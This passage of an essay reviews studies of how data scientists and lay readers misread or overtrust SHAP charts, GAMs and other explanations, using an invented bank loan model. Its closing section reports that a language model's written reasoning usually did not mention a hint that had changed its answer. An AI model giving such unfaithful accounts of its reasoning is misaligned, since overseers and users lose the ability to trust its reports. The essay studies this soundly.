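Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, and even that is generous. The questions practically pointed to the two problems that most people noticed. The other four were in the data, and the 11 participants found them 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one each. Kaur and colleagues also gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

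Their remarks suggest how this happened. Participant P9 looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." P8 ran some checks and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same altered records as the model, so its result was bound to match. P8 also reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", which is trust in the tool's reputation rather than in anything the chart shows.

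Two participants were more sceptical. P7, who used the GAM, objected, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." P4 complained that SHAP displayed an important value "in a way that makes you misinterpret that value", wanted to go back and check every answer, and eventually asked whether this was really an "interpretability tool". The researchers class both as underusing the tools. That may describe their behaviour fairly, but P4 and P7 understood that the charts supply numbers and leave the interpretation to the reader, which the more enthusiastic participants missed.

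*Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis done at the Dutch bank ING, adapted the exercise to credit data and got a partly different result. Nine of the ten data scientists noticed the spike caused by missing values. They did no better than the original participants on the other faults in the data. Two noticed the redundant features, while the duplicate values, the arbitrary categories and the outliers were each noticed by only one. But they were much more cautious about the model. On average, they rated their likelihood of deploying it at 2.85 out of 7, citing reasons such as its low accuracy and their own trouble understanding the charts. None of them cited the popularity of the tools.

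Baghele found little overtrust, but participants often stopped investigating too early. One asked "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" and then rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for reasonableness without pursuing the question. The two studies had only 10 and 11 participants, so chance could explain much of the difference between their results. Still, both groups missed most of the faults in the data, while only one showed much overtrust.

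### Charts with rearranged names

After their exercise, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same census data, models and tools. They showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features that contributed least to the predictions appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. Anyone who examined the explanations critically should have found the rearranged ones less reasonable.

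Participants' confidence in the explanations did not differ between the two versions, but those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model. In effect, they blamed the model for a fault in the chart. This was sensible, since they had no reason to suspect tampering, and a model that really worked as those charts indicated would have deserved distrust. The researchers found the drop reassuring because it showed that people were responding to the charts' content and not merely to their presence.

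But the doubts had no detectable effect on how ready people said the model was to deploy. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants with correct charts and those with rearranged ones. Across the survey, 67.5 percent of participants rated the model as ready, 14.2 percent were neutral, and 18.3 percent gave it a low rating.

Some of this willingness had little to do with the explanations. Most participants who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects, and one said that the performance numbers seemed good. Both models were right about 90 percent of the time on test data, so participants had some reason to view them favourably. Approving a model is also easier in a survey, where nobody will be denied a loan as a result.

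Other participants used the charts and made up stories to fit them. One saw SHAP charts that the researchers had deliberately rearranged to make them unfaithful to the model. This participant wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense", and used this plausible story to vouch for the explanation. By contrast, a participant with correct charts saw that marital status was the top predictor of income and asked whether a lender should really approve married people and not single ones.

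The survey also measured misreading directly by asking people to describe the axes of the charts. On the charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent described the score accurately, 16.4 percent described it partially, 23.4 percent just repeated the axis title, and 54.6 percent did not understand the score. On the other two types of chart, only 1.9 percent described the score accurately. People who misread the scores often thought they were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data.

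Defining an axis in one's own words is a hard test, and someone who fails it may still be able to see which of two bars is longer. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble separating a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. But a data scientist who thinks a SHAP score is a prediction has made a real mistake, and would probably pass it on to coworkers.

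People with charts from the interpretable model, a GAM, answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly than people with SHAP charts, and reported less mental effort. The GAM group was also quicker to doubt the model when the names were rearranged. This is some support for Rudin's preference for interpretable models, although hardly anyone in either group could define the scores on two of the three charts. Participants also expected too much of both tools. Some wanted to use them to check automatically for social bias or unfair outcomes, which neither can do.

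### Experts and novices

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less keen to deploy the model. They were also less confident in the explanations and in the model. The paper calls these last two relationships strong, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Participants thought aloud while using SHAP charts to explore data on Titanic passengers, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the charts and the model. The novices got 80.9 percent right and the experts 74.2 percent, while both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

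These scores don't establish that novices read charts better. Individual results varied so much that the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, as large as the difference itself. "Expert" is also relative here, because the researchers separated the groups mainly by whether people scored above or below about two-thirds on an AI literacy test, and every participant was between 21 and 30 years old. How the two groups used the charts is more informative than their scores.

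The novices studied each chart closely and went back to it before answering questions, which probably helped. But they treated SHAP as the truth about the data and rarely checked it by other means. Women on the Titanic were far more likely to survive than men, but one novice remembered a chart as showing the opposite, then looked at the explanation for an individual passenger and concluded that it fitted. The novice did not check the raw data, which would have exposed the mistake.

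The experts began with their own ideas about the data and used SHAP, if at all, to confirm them. They typically read the tutorial, studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many wanted to know how the software calculated the scores, and when they couldn't find out, they ignored SHAP and wrote their own code. One expert was unsure whether a score of −0.86 "is actually a slope", which it isn't, and was right not to base a decision on it.

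Several other experts mistakenly distrusted SHAP because its charts showed signs that the model had fitted itself too closely to a few unusual passengers. The fault was in the data or the model, and SHAP had helped to reveal it. Only two experts in the study distinguished such a fault from a fault in SHAP. The people who saw rearranged charts in the 2020 survey had made the opposite mistake, blaming the model when the explanation was wrong. A strange chart can mean either that the model is strange or that the chart is wrong, and readers can't tell which from the chart alone.

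Naqvi and colleagues conclude that novices rely on SHAP too much and experts rely on it too little. An expert who ignores a faithful explanation of a faulty model could do as much harm as a novice who believes everything on a SHAP chart, because both leave the fault in the model.

### Working with and without the tools

Everyone in these studies had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether people would have understood the model better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added a comparison group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They divided 119 practitioners among five set-ups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the same census data, again with the false ages. One group worked in an ordinary programming notebook with no explanation tool, but got hints about where to find some basic measures of feature importance. Two groups had ready-made charts, one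 from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, that let them change a person's details and see a new prediction.

| Set-up | People | Correct answers | Average time | Mental effort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
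| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 |

People with tools scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. The interactive tools were no better than the plain charts and took more effort to use. One participant found the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality: people have limited time and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough. They designed the questions to detect this. In one question, participants saw a person's scores but not the prediction, and had to choose what the model had predicted and why. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive scores outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option attributed a low income to the model's strongly negative starting value, which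 stood out on the chart. Another attributed it to the person never having married, which fits a common assumption about who earns well.

People chose one of the plausible options in 39 percent of their answers without tools and in 55 to 65 percent with them. Some plausible options were correct, but many of people's choices were wrong, mainly because they picked whatever was most obvious on the chart.

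The paper argues that explanation tools can impair understanding. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that people with the tools stopped sooner and understood less. The group without tools worked more than four times as long, and we don't know how well the other group would have done if they had spent 20 minutes with their charts. The comparison was also imperfect because the group without tools worked on a different type of model and saw the chart for an individual only if they asked for a hint. A manager might accept one more wrong answer to save 15 minutes, but not if that answer decided whether the bank used a faulty model.

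Experience with machine learning was associated with more accurate reading in the 2020 survey, but not in this experiment. The people who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident. Those without tools were also more cautious about whether the model was ready for real use, so the tools seem to have encouraged some overtrust as well as misreading.

Naqvi and colleagues' experience is a reason for caution about all online samples. They first recruited through public forums and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on the AI literacy test. When they interviewed these people, they found that most knew much less than their scores indicated and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. The 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment also recruited partly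 through social media and removed only obvious spam or gibberish, though both took place before generative AI tools were as widespread.

### Lay readers and what explanations leave out

A loan applicant, unlike a data scientist, can't check an explanation against the data. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The researchers used simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression, so that they could guarantee that every explanation was faithful to the model and any mistake was a misreading.

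Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, one chart ranked the seven measurements by their overall importance to the model. Readers could use it to check whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the chart didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

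The paper's text states the average for open statements only for counterfactuals. The other three figures in the last column are calculated from the paper's regression results, which closely reproduce the averages the text does state.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the question | Correct when it left the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of results as two measurements vary | 85% | About 24% |
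| Ranking of features by importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% | About 27% |

Choosing at random among the three answers would have been right 33 percent of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognising when the explanation left a question open. A general reluctance to answer "cannot infer" may partly explain this. It was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average, perhaps because they assumed that a survey question must have an answer. Applicants who read a refusal letter may well assume, similarly, that the letter answers their questions.

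Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. People understood the map and the ranking best and rated them easiest, but they did significantly worse on the open statements with either one than with counterfactuals. The researchers suggest two reasons, neither of which the experiment tested. People who see that a feature affects a result may assume it is the most important one. And people who understand part of an explanation may feel they understand more than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

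The pattern is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model itself was the hardest explanation to understand, yet people misread it about as often as the easy ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only the counterfactual stood out. Each kind of explanation had its own statements, so some of the differences may come from how tempting a particular statement was. The people who best understood what the explanations showed were neither significantly better nor significantly worse at recognising what the explanations left out, so a company can't assume that customers who pass a test of understanding will know an explanation's limits.

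People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance ranking, or from the model itself, were more confident than those who realised that it did not answer the question. The difference was not significant for the map or the counterfactual.

The result for the model itself suggests that showing people an interpretable model is not always enough for them to understand it. Participants had the whole tree or equation in front of them, but only half correctly answered a question they could have worked out from it. The bank's scoring table is simpler than a logistic regression, and most applicants can add four numbers, but the bank would still be wise to test whether they understand the table.

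### Following wrong advice

A reader can misunderstand an explanation without acting on it, so studies of overtrust look at decisions. Suppose a loan officer is inclined to approve an application but refuses it after seeing that the model recommends refusal. The advice has caused a mistake if the applicant would have repaid, and corrected one if the applicant would have defaulted. A good explanation would make such corrections more common and such mistakes rarer.

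In early experiments, according to Kaur and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to work out what the model would predict when it used fewer features. Neither change affected how willing they were to follow its predictions, but too much transparency made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. If so, they may have overtrusted the model without misreading anything, because they were too busy with the details to notice the error.

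According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, the lay users studied in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) relied on explanations too much and took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. P8 had reasoned similarly about a tool being publicly available.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In a review of recent work, Naqvi and colleagues report that overreliance depends on how hard the task is, how clear the explanation is and what people stand to gain by being right. A well-designed explanation can reduce overreliance by making the advice easier to check. For example, if software reports the total of an invoice and lists the items, a clerk can check the total in seconds and has little reason to take it on trust.

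This also suggests why explanations of loan decisions may help less. However clear the explanation is, nobody can check a prediction about repayment when the decision is made. A loan officer can check only the facts behind it, such as whether the three late payments belong to this applicant. The hopeful and the discouraging results may therefore both be right, but for different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. It recommends measuring whether people recover from errors, because measuring only their confidence and trust is not enough. For feature scores, Cau (2025) calls the evidence on accuracy and overreliance inconclusive.

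*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation can't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

Adding explanations to AI advice improves people's decisions only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose among set answers. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who had the advice alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The type of explanation (feature scores,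 counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real gain may be even smaller.

Explanations could prevent some mistakes and cause others, so a small average gain doesn't rule out larger effects on some people. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found signs of this in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with the help of an AI system, and only some of them saw feature scores for its recommendations. The researchers examined how often participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation.

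The scores made the system seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But it also led people to see the system as more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more switches to wrong answers. There was no comparable effect on how often people replaced their own wrong answer with a correct recommendation.

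The researchers assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how trust and responsibility affect decisions than about how explanations affect perceived transparency. The responsibility effect is still a plausible danger for a bank that relies on a loan officer to catch the model's mistakes. An officer who reads the scores correctly, and feels that they explain the model's decision, may be less inclined to look for mistakes.

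## Does loose wording cause the misreading?

Loose wording probably causes some of the misreading, but nobody has measured how much. In experiments, a system's name affected how much people trusted it, and explanations with no real content sometimes raised trust too. But no experiment seems to have varied the words "explainable" and "interpretable" themselves. People also misread explanations that are faithful to a simple model.

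The case against loose wording has three steps. A word such as "explainable" leads a reader to expect a model's output to include the reason it refused an application. The output contains less than that, so the reader guesses the rest. The reader then repeats the guess as though it had been part of the output, and the next person draws further conclusions from it.

Loose wording and misreading could also occur together for other reasons. The misreading may come first, since someone who has misread a list of scores will probably describe it loosely. Or a company rushing to launch a model may choose vague words and also skip the training its staff need. In either case, better wording alone would do little to prevent misreading.

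### How a claim can grow

The earlier model gives a score of 20 to people with neither a steady income nor savings and 60 to everyone else, and the approval threshold is 50. For an applicant with neither, the steady-income feature got a SHAP score of −15. The statements in the table are invented, and none of the speakers means to mislead.

| Speaker and listener | Statement | What the speaker adds |
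|---|---|---|
| Data scientist to manager | "Income scored −15 against the average applicant." | Very little |
| Manager to loan officer | "Income was the main reason." | A ranking |
| Loan officer to applicant | "Raise your income and you will be approved." | A prediction about what a change would do |
| Bank to the public | "The model is explainable, so it is fair." | A judgement about the whole model |

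The data scientist's statement is nearly right. Strictly, SHAP compares this applicant's result with the average of everyone's results, and the statement leaves out that savings also scored −15. The manager never hears about the savings, and so mistakes one of two equal scores for the main reason.

The loan officer's advice happens to work with this model, since a steady income would lift the applicant from 20 to 60. But suppose the bank's model gave 20 to people with neither, 40 to people with one of the two, and 100 to people with both. The average would still be 50, this applicant would still get 20, and both SHAP scores would still be −15. Yet a steady income would lift the applicant only to 40, and the bank would still refuse the loan. Because the SHAP scores are the same for both models, the officer can't get the advice from them. The officer also treated steady income, a yes-or-no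 fact, as an amount of money.

The bank's public statement doesn't follow from any of this. It relies only on the fact that an explanation exists, generalises from one applicant to all of them, and draws a moral judgement from a description.

Only this last statement contains the word "explainable". The earlier mistakes rely on ordinary words such as "reason", which loan officers can hardly avoid because American law requires lenders to give principal reasons. Banning "explainable" from a bank's brochures would prevent at most the last mistake, so the argument about loose wording has to cover everyday words as well as technical ones.

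### Where explanations change hands

Such a chain has plenty of opportunities to form in real organisations. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, recruited through contacts and referrals. It describes three roles. Builders design and test models. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, check whether the models behave as they should. Consumers use the results, for example to handle a customer's loan request. One person can have several roles.

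P9, a data scientist in banking, described winning over the legal, compliance and fair-lending teams by giving them plots and other information so that they could "carry that up the chain". As those teams came to trust the work, P9's team gained more freedom in its choice of models and in how much monitoring they needed. A misunderstanding at this point could therefore weaken the checks that might have caught it.

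The loan officer's mistake has a plausible motive too. P6, the head of AI at another bank, said that the bank's representatives want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations they can use to turn a refusal into an approval. A feature score doesn't show how to do that, although it can seem to.

A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that including an explanation could be reassuring, as a sign of "due diligence", whether or not it explained any particular decision. P21, a design manager at a software company, worried about colleagues who build on one another's confidence until "we get layered assumptions on top of assumptions". This is close to the last step of the argument, although P21 was talking about enthusiasm for AI in general. The interviews show that people pass explanations on and have reasons to overstate them. They don't show anyone doing so, because nobody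 followed a particular statement from one person to the next.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) examines who receives explanations, using interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of those people described how their organisations had used explanations. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Of the paper's eight examples of deployed explanations, five went to engineers, three went to domain experts, and none went to the people the decisions affected.

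If that pattern is typical, a refused applicant seldom sees the scores. The loan officer sees them and tells the applicant something about them, which the applicant has no way to check.

Bhatt and colleagues also heard from a research scientist who felt that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and they report that it sometimes became a checkbox. In such an organisation, executives first announce "explainability" as a goal, and engineers then look for some output that will satisfy it.

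People who use explanation methods at work often know little about how the scores are calculated. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the details of any other method. All 26 focused on the top five to eight features, and 21 also looked at whether certain features counted for or against the result.

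Twenty-four of the 26 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. One asked, "How do you expect me to use it meaningfully?" These people knew they lacked a measure of accuracy, and a more modest name for the scores would not have given them one.

Two surveys by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that the gaps in definitions and user testing begin in research. Only 11 percent of the 617 papers in their first survey formally defined what they meant to achieve, and only 11 percent included a study with human users. Most new methods are therefore published without a precise statement of what they explain or a test of what readers take from them.

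Their second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used such methods. Fifteen (44.1 percent) found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5 percent) did not evaluate whether their explanations were correct. Five of these assumed that they were, because the explanations matched what they expected, and the other three weren't sure.

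The five who trusted their expectations did what the second step of the argument describes, but the survey can't show that a word created those expectations. They may have come from knowledge of the subject. The sample is also small and mostly academic, with 24 respondents from universities and only six from industry. The paper nevertheless describes some of these results as percentages of "practitioners", which is a broader claim than the sample supports.

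### Changing only the name

The best evidence that words matter comes from experiments in which people read about the same system under different names. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two such experiments, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten names, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "decision support system", and rated what that name brought to mind, with no other information about the system.

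The name made a large difference to some ratings. It accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and 11 percent in how complex it seemed. A company could use "artificial intelligence", "decision support system" or "sophisticated statistical model" for the same product, but people credited "artificial intelligence" with more competence than the other two, so a name can create an expectation by itself.

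The same people also rated how well the system would do, compared with a human, at 13 tasks such as predicting the weather or evaluating job applications. But these ratings didn't differ significantly between "artificial intelligence" and any other name. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every name as meaning just "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 participants read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. The text gave the system one of six names or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they rated decisions by the "algorithm" and the "sophisticated statistical model"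 as fairer.

People judged a decision fairer when only the name had changed, which is quite close to the invented bank's claim about fairness. But the name had no effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just, which included a question about bias. The trust and fairness results each rest on a single question. The researchers think small effects may cancel out when they average several questions, but it's also possible that the name affects a first impression and matters less when people consider specific points.

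No name got the best ratings in every task, either. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable trust and fairness ratings when the system evaluated Chris's calls, but the least favourable when it assigned his maintenance work. So we can't assume that an impressive word always raises trust. "Explainable" might reassure a loan applicant but make an engineer suspicious. The two sceptics in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 exercise seem to have reacted like the engineer, since they thought the charts fell short of what an "explanation system" or an "interpretability tool" should provide.

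There are two reasons not to apply the experiment directly to product labels. First, it used names for kinds of system, while "explainable" describes a quality the system is supposed to have. Second, the participants had almost nothing except the name to judge by, while someone at the bank also has the charts, the accuracy figures and some experience of the model, any of which could outweigh a label.

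An experiment that used longer texts found less effect on trust. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) divided 280 Italians into three groups, which read either a history of AI, a text about its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated AI systems in six situations. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly above the level in the tiramisu group. The setting mattered more. People trusted the systems most in insurance, somewhat less in medicine and least in personal relationships.

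The two results are compatible. Guidi and colleagues gave people a general introduction before the task, and readers may not have connected it with the systems they rated later. Langer and colleagues put the name in the description of the decision itself. A company's general statement about its "transparent AI" is more like the introduction, whereas a label at the top of a chart is more like the name in the description.

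### Explanations without content

If people respond to the label "explanation" more than to the explanation's content, an empty explanation should work about as well as a real one. Researchers call these empty explanations placebic. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from a psychology experiment in which someone with a few pages to copy asked to go first at a library copying machine. People agreed 60 percent of the time when the person gave no reason, 94 percent when the person said they were in a rush, and 93 percent when the person said only that they had "to make copies", which doesn't explain why they should go first.

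Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals with a nutrition app for a mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten were told that the app used the details to work out things such as calorie needs, and were shown how certain its recommendations were.

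Two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed in the group given empty explanations, as did all ten in the group given real ones. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the mother disliked it. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The groups were so small that the researchers only described the results and didn't test them statistically, so this is weaker support for the argument than it looks. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. People in one group read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is empty, the promise of the best result isn't, and the four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for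 the mother. Some of the effect may therefore come from a plain claim that the app was right.

A larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to decide when someone should start claiming a Social Security pension. Everyone saw the correct answers during practice. A third also got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and the rest got none. Then all three groups took a test without help.

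| Explanations during practice | People | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 63 | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 63 | 2.52 years |

The useful explanations led to smaller errors than the empty ones, which were no better than no explanation. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent either way. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could have shipped the empty version without noticing that people learned nothing from its explanations.

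But the empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. This counts against the idea that merely getting an explanation pleases people. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that other parts of the exercise may have satisfied everyone already. They measured satisfaction, which isn't the same as trust, since someone can enjoy working with an agent without following its advice.

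Earlier studies that they summarise have mixed results on whether people respond to an explanation's content. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. In a study by Liu, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. Nourani and colleagues showed one group meaningful heatmaps for an image task and another group meaningless ones. The two groups differed significantly in confidence, so those readers did respond to the content.

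Bad explanations can even reduce reliance on AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether particular Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some got an AI prediction with a "bogus" explanation that sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI made the prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, which may be easier with a song than with a pension or a loan because most people have an opinion about songs.

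Genuine explanations don't reliably raise trust either. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which neither explaining the whole model nor explaining a single prediction had a robust effect on how much people relied on the AI. Telling people how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. If real explanations can fail to change trust, the word "explainable" alone is unlikely to change it reliably.

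Together, these experiments support a modest version of the argument. Something that looks like an explanation can raise trust when people have little else to judge by, but the effect often disappears when they have their own opinions or can see results. The experiments all measure trust, satisfaction, reliance or performance, and none measures what people mistakenly believed about the explanation, so they provide better evidence about overtrust than about misreading.

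### Other causes

A chart's presentation can mislead people without any change in its wording. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the American bar exam. Using only race and gender, it predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less than the 94.8 percent from predicting that everyone passes.

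In one study, 83 people each saw eight candidates. The first group saw only some background on the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second group also saw accuracy figures. The third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it helped people see how the model worked. The third group agreed with the model on 82.6 percent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups, and was more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The third group also trusted the model more than the first group did.

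No one fully worked out what the model was doing. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 people noticed some problem with race or gender. People in the other groups noticed such problems less often. The extra detail they were given seems to have distracted them or made the model look more thorough. The researchers call such detail "trust junk".

Correll and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the amount of information, its appearance and its subject each affected trust. But they called the model an "AI system" for every participant, so its name can't explain the difference in trust. A bank could describe its software precisely and still lead people to trust it too much by filling the page with irrelevant charts.

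Better charts can also correct people's impressions. An experiment in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested explanations of biased models. Some charts explicitly showed the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect, while others left readers to work these out. The explicit charts improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and made people slightly more aware of bias and slightly less trusting. Showing explicit values is partly a matter of design and partly one of wording, so this result gives some support to the view that vague communication causes misreading. However, renaming the product would not have removed the vagueness, because it was in the chart.

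A tool's popularity may also lead people to misread its explanations. Popularity reassured one participant in Kaur and colleagues' study. Of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, 16 gave popularity as part of the reason they chose a method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, and only ten cited rigorous research. Someone who trusts SHAP because it is widely used would probably still trust it if it had a plainer name.

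People would also take mental shortcuts whatever a product was called. When they are in a hurry, they notice the longest bar on a chart and accept the first story that fits it. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study drew unsupported conclusions even from faithful explanations of simple models. A precise label might discourage some of these guesses, but product names don't cause people's habit of expecting an answer to every question.

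Commercial incentives are different because they may cause misreading through the choice of words. A supplier that wants to reassure buyers has a reason to choose a flattering name, a dashboard that looks complete and a short list of warnings. If buyers then overtrust the product, the name may have contributed very little. Inside companies, many of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority in their interpretability work. They didn't describe this as deception, and a team with a sound model does need to persuade people to use it. But a team that benefits from trust has less reason to correct a colleague who reads too much into a chart.

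Expectations about AI also have commercial value. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), reports research in which people did better at a task because they believed an AI was helping them. One of the researchers, Welsch, calls this a placebo effect and says it makes such products hard to evaluate. According to the article, marketing makes effective use of it. The claim about marketing is an observation, not a measurement, but it suggests why companies might hesitate to give up a word that customers like.

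Most of these causes can act together. A manager may expect reasons because the product is called explainable, see a long bar next to "income", and need to tell the loan officer something soon. The experiments use different tasks and measure different outcomes, so nobody can yet rank the causes by how much they contribute.

### An experiment on the words themselves

Researchers could test the effect of the wording by giving everyone the same refused application with the same two SHAP scores of −15, and changing only the heading. Some people would see "Explainable AI report", some "Interpretability report" and some "Feature scores". Before showing the scores, the researchers would ask people what they expected to learn from them, which would directly test the first step of the argument.

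They would then ask questions with known answers, such as whether a steady income would have led to approval. The right answer to that question is "cannot tell from this", because the two small models described earlier produce identical scores but opposite results. They could also ask whether the model treats people fairly and whether savings mattered less than income. If "explainable" raised expectations but wrong answers were equally common under every heading, the argument would fail at its second step.

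To test the third step, each person would write one sentence about the result for someone who hadn't seen the scores, who would then write one for the next person. After three hand-offs, judges who didn't know the original heading would count the claims that the scores don't support. A heading that makes no difference to someone looking at the chart might still make a large difference to someone who hears only that the bank has an "explainable" model.

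Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half the readers answer wrongly under one heading and 40 percent do under another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people for each heading, or nearly 1,200 for all three. They should include loan officers, data scientists and members of the public, since a data scientist may attach a definite meaning to a word that means little to a loan applicant.

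## What counts as an explanation when the model is a language model?

People now describe at least four things as explanations of a language model: the reason it gives when someone asks why, the reasoning it writes before answering, the sources it cites, and researchers' analysis of the network inside it. None of them is a complete and reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested the written reasoning most, and in the best-known test it usually didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. AI laboratories mostly reserve the word "interpretability" for the analysis of the network, which is not what a bank's compliance team usually means by it.

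### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose the bank replaces its decision trees with a language model that reads each application and recommends approving or refusing it. When the model recommends refusing one, the loan officer types "Why?", and the model replies that the debt ratio is too high.

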